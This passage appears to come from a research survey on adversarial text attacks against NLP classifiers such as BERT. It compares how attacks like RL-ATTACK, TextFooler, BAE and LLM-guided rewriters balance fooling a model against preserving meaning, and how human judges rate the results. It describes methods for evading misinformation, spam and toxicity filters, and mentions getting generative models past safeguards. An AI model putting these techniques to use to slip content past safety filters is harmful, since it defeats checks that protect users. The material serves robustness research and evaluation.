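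Even with equal weights, a text that reverses the meaning can score almost as high as an unaltered one. An unaltered text that the victim classifies with 95% confidence scores about 0.53. A reversed text with a mutual implication of 0.05 scores 0.52 if it fools the victim almost completely. Kassem and Saad guard against this by discarding texts with a mutual implication below 0.5 and training on the rest.

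Training on those texts raised BERT's accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 90.9% to 91.2%, but lowered it from 53.5% to 52.4% when BERT had to choose among five grades of sentiment. On news stories, accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.5% with texts from the trained rewriter and to 94.2% with texts from an ordinary paraphraser, so the adversarial reward contributed little there.

### A rewriter trained by backpropagation

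An attacker with access to the victim's weights can train the rewriter without policy gradients. *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) passes blends of word embeddings from the rewriter to the victim, much as GBDA does. The victim, the similarity encoder and the language detector tokenize text differently, so a fixed table maps the rewriter's vocabulary to each of theirs. The gradient of every goal can then flow back to the rewriter's weights.

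The loss is a weighted sum with cut-offs. For example, the similarity term has zero gradient once similarity reaches 0.75, and the other terms can then lower the similarity again. Other terms penalise switching language, drifting from the original paraphraser and producing a batch of texts that are too alike.

Roth and colleagues set the weights and cut-offs by hand for each dataset, partly by reading the output and judging its quality. Longer training made the attacks stronger but the text worse, so they decided when to stop using a second weighted score that combined attack strength with text quality.

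Their ablations give selected examples but no success rates. With the similarity term, the review "These raw cashews are delicious and fresh" became "I'll like this raw cashew". Without it, the rewriter produced "I'm going to eat these raw cashiers". Without the language term, the German review "Super, hilft schnell" ("Great, helps quickly") became "Solch ein ayuda!", which ends with the Spanish word for help.

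Training with the full objective did not always preserve the meaning either. One French review calls a new battery disappointing and barely better than the old one, but the rewritten version says the new battery is much better. The victim model changed its label from negative to positive, as any reader would, yet the pair's similarity was 0.75 and the text appears among the successful attacks.

### RL-ATTACK and the weight that made no difference

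The rewriters above produce whole sentences, but RL-ATTACK only substitutes tokens. Chen and colleagues start from BERT, which can already propose words to fill a gap, and train a small part of it to propose words that mislead a particular victim model. During training, RL-ATTACK replaces tokens at random positions and uses the victim's response as the reward.

They tried three versions of the attack reward. Let $C$ be the victim model's confidence in the correct label before the text is rewritten and $C'$ its confidence afterwards.

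| Version | Reward | Confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.4 | Confidence falls from 0.6 to 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $C - C'$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | $\text{sigmoid}(C - C')$ | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| C | $C\,(C - C')$ | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Version B compresses the reward into a narrower range, and version C gives more credit for texts on which the victim was confident. Because the training step has no baseline and version B is always positive, even a substitution that raises the victim's confidence becomes more probable after the step, though less so than a useful one. These effects average out over many samples, but they add noise.

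The similarity term is the cosine from the Universal Sentence Encoder, and $\alpha$ is again the weight on the attack.

The program deletes tokens one at a time to find the three that most affect the victim's prediction. It then tries up to 40 proposals at each position, keeps those that lower the victim's confidence most, and stops when the label flips. The victims were BERT classifiers trained on two natural language inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and the attack changed only the second sentence of each pair. The table includes the same program with an untrained BERT. HQA-Attack uses only the victim's predicted labels, not its confidence.

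| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Queries | Similarity | Tokens changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | RL-ATTACK | 2.0% | 13 | 0.65 | 5.1% |
| SNLI | Untrained BERT | 5.7% | 18 | 0.60 | 6.0% |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 4.0% | 60 | 0.45 | 18.5% |
| SNLI | BERT-Attack | 5.7% | 16 | 0.40 | 12.4% |
| SNLI | HQA-Attack | 1.3% | 1,000 | 0.54 | 15.9% |
| MNLI | RL-ATTACK | 0.9% | 15 | 0.70 | 3.2% |
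| MNLI | Untrained BERT | 3.0% | 14 | 0.58 | 4.5% |
| MNLI | TextFooler | 9.6% | 78 | 0.57 | 15.2% |
| MNLI | BERT-Attack | 7.9% | 19 | 0.55 | 8.8% |
| MNLI | HQA-Attack | 2.9% | 1,000 | 0.64 | 12.1% |

RL-ATTACK succeeds more often and stays closer to the original text than the other attacks that use confidence scores. But these runs used version A with $\alpha = 1$, which removes the similarity term from the reward, so a balanced reward can't explain the higher similarity. A more likely explanation is that better proposals flip the label after fewer changes, which leaves more of the original intact. Most of the attack's strength also comes from the search, since the untrained version already reduced the victim model's accuracy on MNLI to 3.0%.

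The last column may understate how much of the text RL-ATTACK changes. A rate of 3.2% means one changed token in about 31. A typical second sentence is shorter than that, so the count probably includes the first sentence, which the attack never changes. If the other attacks' figures count only the second sentence, the figures are not comparable. An average similarity of 0.65 to 0.70 is also low compared with the minimum of 0.8 that Roth and colleagues require, although they use a different encoder.

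The trade-off that $\alpha$ is meant to control did not appear in their tests. In a separate experiment on getting generative models past safeguards, they tried 99 combinations of the three reward versions, eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and three limits on the number of edits. Between 64% and 80% of attacks failed, and no value of $\alpha$ was consistently better than the others.

This is odd, because at $\alpha = 0$ the model gets no reward for a successful attack. If it attacks about as well as a model rewarded only for success, the training in that sweep can't have had much influence. Each setting was scored on only 50 inputs, so small effects would have been hard to detect. The sweep's results also cover only attack success, so they don't show whether a higher weight on similarity made the texts more faithful.

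### Alternating between two losses

When rewards are on different scales, there may be no fixed weight that balances them. Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) met this problem in *ToxiGAN*, which generates toxic text to train classifiers that detect it, because genuine examples are scarce. One loss falls as the generated text moves away from neutral sentences, and the other falls as a second network, the discriminator, rates the text as more likely to be a genuine example of its class. *ToxiGAN* aims to write correctly labelled examples rather than to fool a victim model, but its two goals still compete in training a single generator, as the goals of an attack do.

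The two losses differed in size and variability, and the dominant loss changed during training. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the weighted sum and updated the generator on each loss in turn. They no longer had to choose a weight, but the difference in scale remained. With plain gradient descent, two small steps, one on each loss, have nearly the same effect as one step on their equally weighted sum. Alternating the updates would correct the difference in scale only if each loss also had its own normalisation or step size.

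They also argue that adding conflicting rewards makes the training signal noisier. Their own formula for the variance points the other way:

$$\text{Var}(\alpha A + \beta B) = \alpha^2\,\text{Var}(A) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(B) + 2\alpha\beta\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

If texts that score well on one reward tend to score badly on the other, the covariance is negative and the variance of the sum falls. The main risk is that the rewards cancel out and leave little signal.

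Adding ToxiGAN's texts to the training data raised BERT's average F1 score on hateful classes from 44.0 to 46.7 across four datasets. Without the loss that pushes text away from neutral sentences, the score was 45.7. This loss therefore helped, but none of the ablations added the two losses together, so they do not show that alternating between them is better.

### Goals given in words

A capable language model can attempt the whole task without further training. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), written instructions tell a model to mislead the classifier and keep the meaning. After each attempt, the model gets feedback on whether the label changed and whether the text was similar enough, for up to eight rounds. In the more elaborate of two versions, the model also explains the classifier's decision and revises its own instructions.

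When GPT-4o attacked a classifier based on GPT-4o, this version succeeded on 47% to 97% of inputs, depending on the dataset. The range was 61% to 100% for Llama-3-70B, which, like GPT-4o, is no longer a current model.

There are no weights to set, so the minimum similarity grade controls the trade-off. Raising it from 5 to 7 out of 10 lowered Llama's success on spam text messages from 63% to 41%, and GPT-4o's success on false political claims from 71% to 60%. In two other tests with GPT-4o, success rose by two or three percentage points, apparently because the model's answers vary from run to run.

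The shortcuts resemble those of trained rewriters, although the model's weights stay fixed. Llama sometimes kept only fragments of a spam message, and the copy of Llama that graded similarity still gave the result a high mark. Rewritten abusive messages often became less aggressive, and if the abuse is gone, "not offensive" is the correct label. On hateful and offensive tweets, Llama succeeded 99% of the time with an average grade of 7.7, but the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the same pairs an average similarity of 0.10.

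MGDA and PCGrad can't balance goals stated like this, because written feedback has no length and two comments have no dot product. The goals can still interfere with one another. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, studied this in prompts for language models that act as judges, scoring summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. One model criticises the judge's scores, another turns the criticism into suggestions, and a third rewrites the judge's instructions. (The underlying method is also called TextGrad, but it has no connection with the attack of that name.)

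The second model's suggestions scored 9.0 out of 10 for focus on the criterion when it handled one criterion at a time, but only 3.7 when it handled all four together. The third model followed the suggestions closely in both cases, so vague advice ended up in the prompt.

In a second experiment, without feedback, Darshan and Divekar put the best instruction found separately for each of the four criteria into one prompt. The average correlation with human scores fell from 0.305 with separate prompts to 0.220, below the 0.284 from simply asking for a rating from 1 to 5.

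They suggest that long instructions dominate short ones, much as a large gradient dominates a small one. The instruction for fluency had about 800 tokens, while the one for relevance had about four. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation for relevance rose in the combined prompt, from 0.168 to 0.257, and the largest fall was for consistency, from 0.363 to 0.105.

The loss of focus also did less harm with stronger models. When Darshan and Divekar repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v4, every way of combining the criteria improved on the starting prompt. Keeping the suggestions separate until a single final rewrite gave the best correlation, 0.429. Combining all four criteria when writing the suggestions gave 0.418, a small difference given that each score is an average of only three runs.

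An attack guided by written feedback could likewise keep its comments on the victim's error, the meaning and the grammar separate until the final rewrite. *From Insight to Exploit* does not test whether this would help, because it passes on the victim's answer and the similarity verdict together and has no separate check on grammar.

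## Do the measured gains hold up with human readers?

A method can score well on attack success, meaning and grammar, but the scores can be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* gives an example from natural language inference. The first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the classifier correctly predicts that "Two men are sitting down" follows from it. An attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly predicts a contradiction with 99.9% confidence. But the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the original and altered versions a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with a similarity threshold of 0.9 would count the change as a success.

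In a weighted sum, this edit adds only 0.07 to the meaning loss. It also passed a fluency check, which rejected any word to which GPT-2 assigned less than about a seventh of the probability of the word it replaced. "Women" and "standing" are common words that occur in similar contexts to "men" and "sitting". A rare but accurate synonym can easily raise perplexity more than a common antonym does.

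Searching over many edits makes these errors more frequent. Suppose a similarity check wrongly accepts 2% of the edits that change the meaning. If an attack tries 200 such edits and the errors are independent, the chance that the check accepts at least one is 98%. Edits that change the meaning are also more likely than faithful ones to flip the label, because a good classifier should change its answer when the meaning changes.

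The same paper ran two attacks at a range of thresholds to measure how easily a similarity check fails. One replaced at least three words with antonyms and succeeded if the similarity stayed above the threshold. The other was an ordinary synonym attack on a classifier, and it succeeded more than twice as often. This suggests that most reported successes are genuine, but it assumes that swapping in dictionary synonyms never changes the meaning.

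The Universal Sentence Encoder separated the two kinds of edit better than BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. With BERT as the classifier, it scored 0.73 to BERTScore's 0.59 on one inference dataset (1 is best), but only 0.383 to 0.382 on film reviews. GBDA and MANGO both use BERTScore as the loss term for meaning, so they may be optimising the weaker measure.

### Thresholds that match human judgement

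*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, reported that people labeled the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues suspected that the word "similar" was part of the problem, since people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. Their survey therefore asked whether the meaning was preserved. Ten crowdworkers rated each of 100 texts per attack and dataset. GeneticAttack's texts averaged 2.70 out of 5, below even TextFooler's 3.28.

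They then looked for similarity thresholds at which the average rating reached 4. These were 0.9 between a word and its replacement, up from 0.5 in TextFooler, and 0.98 between whole sentences. The sentence encoder was a version of BERT, so this 0.98 is not equivalent to 0.98 on the Universal Sentence Encoder. The table gives TextFooler's success rate against BERT before and after they applied these thresholds and added a grammar check.

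| Dataset | Original constraints | Human-matched constraints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall in success rate came from the word threshold. Without it, the rate rose to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Removing only the sentence threshold raised the rate to between 23% and 45%, and removing only the grammar check added less than two points. In this attack, at least, preserving meaning reduces success more than preserving grammar does, although the strict word threshold may already exclude many ungrammatical swaps.

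The new success rates probably understate how vulnerable BERT is, because a strict threshold also rejects faithful texts that the encoder scores too low, and the attack used the same simple search as before. Human judgement is also a rough standard, since on average only about five of the ten judges chose the most common rating for a text.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* covered more attacks and many more people. Each of its 378 participants first read five altered and five unaltered reviews, never two versions of the same one. They labeled each review's sentiment and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they compared four other altered reviews with the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 4. The reviews had at most 50 words, and all the altered ones had fooled a small variant of BERT.

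| Attack | Correct label from readers | Suspected as altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
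| None (original reviews) | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack, IGA is another genetic attack, and Kuleshov is a greedy search. Overall, readers labelled 71.9% of the altered reviews correctly. They also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the 17-point difference is a better estimate of the alterations' effect than the 28% error rate.

BAE had the highest similarity in Gaiński and Bałazy's test on long film reviews, at 0.95, yet people choosing between two labels got its texts right barely more often than chance. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack all take their replacements from masked language models, which propose words that fit the context even if they change the meaning. TextFooler instead uses word vectors that place antonyms far apart. PSO's 63.5% is close to the 66.7% that film fans gave it in the HydraText study.

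The average suspicion score of 60.3% may be too high for typical output. Suspicion rose with the number of altered words, and the sample gave equal weight to reviews with few and many alterations, up to 40% of the text. Real attacks may seldom alter that much. FGA and IGA never alter more than 20%, which may have lowered their suspicion scores.

The study also concludes that grammar errors do not make readers suspicious, but this conclusion may rest on a misread table. The questionnaire asked whether each text followed the rules of grammar. If the table lists the answers to that question, readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they considered grammatical. The same misreading would explain why people seemed to find fewer errors in heavily altered texts while LanguageTool found more.

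### What should replace imperceptibility?

Tonni and colleagues study whether altered text makes readers suspect tampering, because edits to a text can't be imperceptible in the way that changes to an image can, and readers of a review or an email normally see only one version. Since suspicion comes in degrees, the researchers collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews on a scale from 1 (certainly written by a human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer).

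The original reviews averaged 2.05. GeneticAttack and TextFooler came close, at 2.23 and 2.24, while a character-level attack averaged 2.55 and BAE 2.68. BAE therefore raised the most suspicion here, although it had raised less than TextFooler in the survey of 378 readers. Tonni and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Similarity scores were almost useless for predicting how suspicious the judges found a sentence. The strongest correlation, with a learned measure called BLEURT, was −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. The correlation with BERTScore's F1 was −0.09. The ratings were noisy, as all three judges agreed on only 43 of the 315 sentences that received three ratings. But a model trained to predict suspicion reached a correlation of 0.52, so the ratings do contain a signal that similarity scores don't capture. An attacker who needs unsuspicious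 text would have to make low suspicion a separate goal.

Tonni and colleagues added a limit on predicted suspicion to TextFooler's constraints. For each of 23 pairs of texts, they asked five judges which version a human had written. The majority chose the version from the constrained attack in 18 pairs. The pairs came from texts whose predicted suspicion was high and could be lowered, so the result doesn't show how well the constraint works on typical texts. The judges did not rate whether the less suspicious versions kept the original meaning.

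### Fact-checking, privacy and deception

The widest gap between automatic and human results comes from a competition. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe how six teams attacked classifiers that detect misinformation. The automatic score for each text was a product:

$$\text{score} = \text{success} \times \text{BLEURT similarity} \times \text{character similarity},$$

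where success is 0 or 1. For the human evaluation, the organisers took 100 successful attacks from each team. Two people judged whether each text preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense, and a third settled disagreements. The texts came from fact-checking, which the organisers chose because small edits there can easily change the meaning.

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* that the judges found only 7% of the texts in the team's own entry preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. In the team's later automatic tests on the same task and classifier, the attack succeeded every time, with a BLEURT similarity of 0.84 and a character similarity of 0.97.

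Their program uses a masked language model to suggest words that fit a gap, then keeps the ones that most affect the classifier. One result was "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants", where the original ended with "together". Across the successful texts on all tasks, the attack introduced "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488. It also uses BLEURT to choose its final text, so the BLEURT similarity score partly measures how well the attack optimised it.

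Automatic scores can also be too low. Another team replaced letters with lookalikes, such as "l" with "1". It came last in the automatic ranking, but human judges ranked its texts high.

Similarity scores miss grammatical problems as well. Faustini, McIver and colleagues (2024), in *IDT*, studied attacks that protect privacy by hiding an author's gender, age, location or native language while leaving the sentiment or topic of the text recognisable. The standard attacks they compared often changed parts of speech, even with a limit on cosine similarity. On reviews, only 52% to 59% of TextFooler's texts kept every word's part of speech. It changed "I would certainly recommend" to "I would certainly commended". (TextFooler does filter by part of speech, but this implementation lets nouns and verbs replace each other.)

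IDT requires each replacement word to have the same part of speech as the original, but in its developers' tests, readers did not find its texts more fluent than TextFooler's. They rated IDT 3.36 out of 5 on essays and 3.80 on reviews, compared with 3.59 and 3.84 for TextFooler. The rule still allowed IDT to change "recommend parcel hero", where "parcel hero" is a company name, to "recommend parcel entertainer". These ratings cover only 20 texts per attack and dataset. In a separate test, people still recognised the topic of 95% of IDT's essay sentences and the sentiment of 96% of its reviews. This may be because IDT avoids changing the words that matter most for these labels.

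Some rewritten texts hold up better. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) tested statements that a language model had rewritten to make lies look truthful. Given a summary of the events described, 244 people rated how realistic the statements were, and they rated the rewritten statements as highly as the originals. A later study, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), used a similar check on rewrites by people and by models. The check excluded 70 of 293 human rewrites for fitting the summary too poorly, but none of the models' rewrites.

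These results suggest that a language model can rewrite a whole statement without the damage that word-by-word attacks often cause. But the test is fairly lenient, because a rewrite can drop or change details and still fit a short summary. The correct label is also easier to preserve for deception than for sentiment, because a reworded lie is usually still a lie, while replacing one adjective can make a favourable review unfavourable.

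### A fair comparison of balancing methods

None of these human studies compares ways of balancing the goals, such as fixed weights and MGDA. Such a comparison would need to give each attack the same number of queries, because an attack can use extra queries both to succeed more often and to make its texts more faithful. For example, GeneticAttack's search kept a small lead over TextFooler's under the human-matched constraints of Morris and colleagues, but it used 4,432 queries per review, while TextFooler's used 27. The comparison should also account for tuning. Fazla and colleagues chose separate settings for each dataset and classifier, which would give their attack an advantage over one that used the same settings throughout.

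A single success rate can also hide which method is better. Suppose two methods attack the same ten reviews. Method A fools the victim model on five of them, with similarities of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93. Method B fools it on eight, with similarities from 0.91 down to 0.84 in steps of 0.01.

| Minimum similarity | Success of A | Success of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.85 | 50% | 70% |
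| 0.90 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 0% |

B looks much better at a threshold of 0.80 and A does at 0.90, though only the threshold has changed. Average similarity would not show which method is better either, because A's average of 0.95 covers only the five reviews it flipped, and those may have been the easiest.

Plotting the success rate against the threshold, as the TransFool study does, shows the whole trade-off. Researchers can summarise the plot in one number with the hypervolume, the area that a method's front dominates, measured from a chosen worst point. Here it is the area under the success curve. Measured from a similarity of 0.80, it is 0.075 for A and 0.060 for B. But measured from 0.70, it is 0.125 for A and 0.140 for B, so the ranking reverses again. Researchers therefore need to justify the starting point, which is ideally the lowest similarity at which people still agree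 that the meaning is unchanged.

The evaluation should also include measures that the attack did not optimise. A second similarity encoder helps, but it may share the first one's weaknesses, such as scoring antonyms as similar. A large language model can also judge the altered text. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to assess film reviews altered to fool BERT. LBA had the highest scores of five attacks, with 66.2% for keeping the original label and 38.0% for fluency. However, the same study found that these attacks could fool a GPT-4o model on many reviews when they targeted it directly, so it is not an entirely reliable judge of their output.

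People therefore need to check that the correct label still applies to the altered text. For reading comprehension, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) has two people answer the question from the altered passage alone, and a third person answers if only one of them was right. This is better than asking whether two texts are similar, because it tests whether the correct answer still holds, which is what makes an adversarial example valid. Judges should also be tested on unaltered texts to measure how often they make mistakes anyway.

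Checking with human readers whether texts keep their correct labels can change how attacks rank. An attack that flips the model's prediction on 90% of texts but preserves the correct label in only 55% of those has a true success rate of 49.5%. One that flips the prediction on 60% and preserves the correct label in 86% of those reaches 51.6%.

Small samples can't reliably detect differences of that size. If people correctly label about 80% of each method's texts, and judge 100 texts per method, a ten-point difference between two methods is less than two standard errors. For a five-point difference to reach two standard errors, they would need to judge about 500 texts per method. The number of judges also matters, and *Q-FAKER* (2025), which introduced a black-box attack, used only four.

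### When an imperfect example is enough

A clumsy text can still expose a real error. "A grates, lanky flick" is bad English, but it is still an unfavourable review, and a classifier that labels it favourable is wrong. Such texts are often good enough for finding faults in a model. If a misinformation classifier's answer repeatedly changes when the word "facts" is inserted, its developers have learned something useful about the words it relies on, although they should confirm it on texts whose correct label stays the same after the insertion.

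Awkward grammar may not matter to an attacker. Yangyi Chen and colleagues, whose 2022 paper Tonni and colleagues discuss, point out that someone trying to get an offensive comment past a filter only needs it to stay offensive, even if it is badly written. But a fake review or phishing email also has to convince a reader.

The reply fails when an attack changes the correct label or leaves the text without one. The inference model that labeled sitting men and standing women a contradiction made no error. "Stopped being pants" is neither true nor false in any useful sense, so a model that gives a confident answer to it may be overconfident, but it has not got a fact wrong.

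For adversarial training, wrong labels are a bigger concern than clumsy grammar. When Morris and colleagues trained BERT on texts from the human-matched attack, its accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, whereas training on TextFooler's texts had lowered it. BERT still became no more robust. The human-matched set had only 825 texts, compared with TextFooler's 7,382, so quality may not explain the whole difference.

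A few valid examples are not enough to estimate how often a model fails, because every invalid example inflates the failure rate. They are also not enough to compare balancing methods, which are meant partly to increase the share of texts that keep their meaning and grammar.
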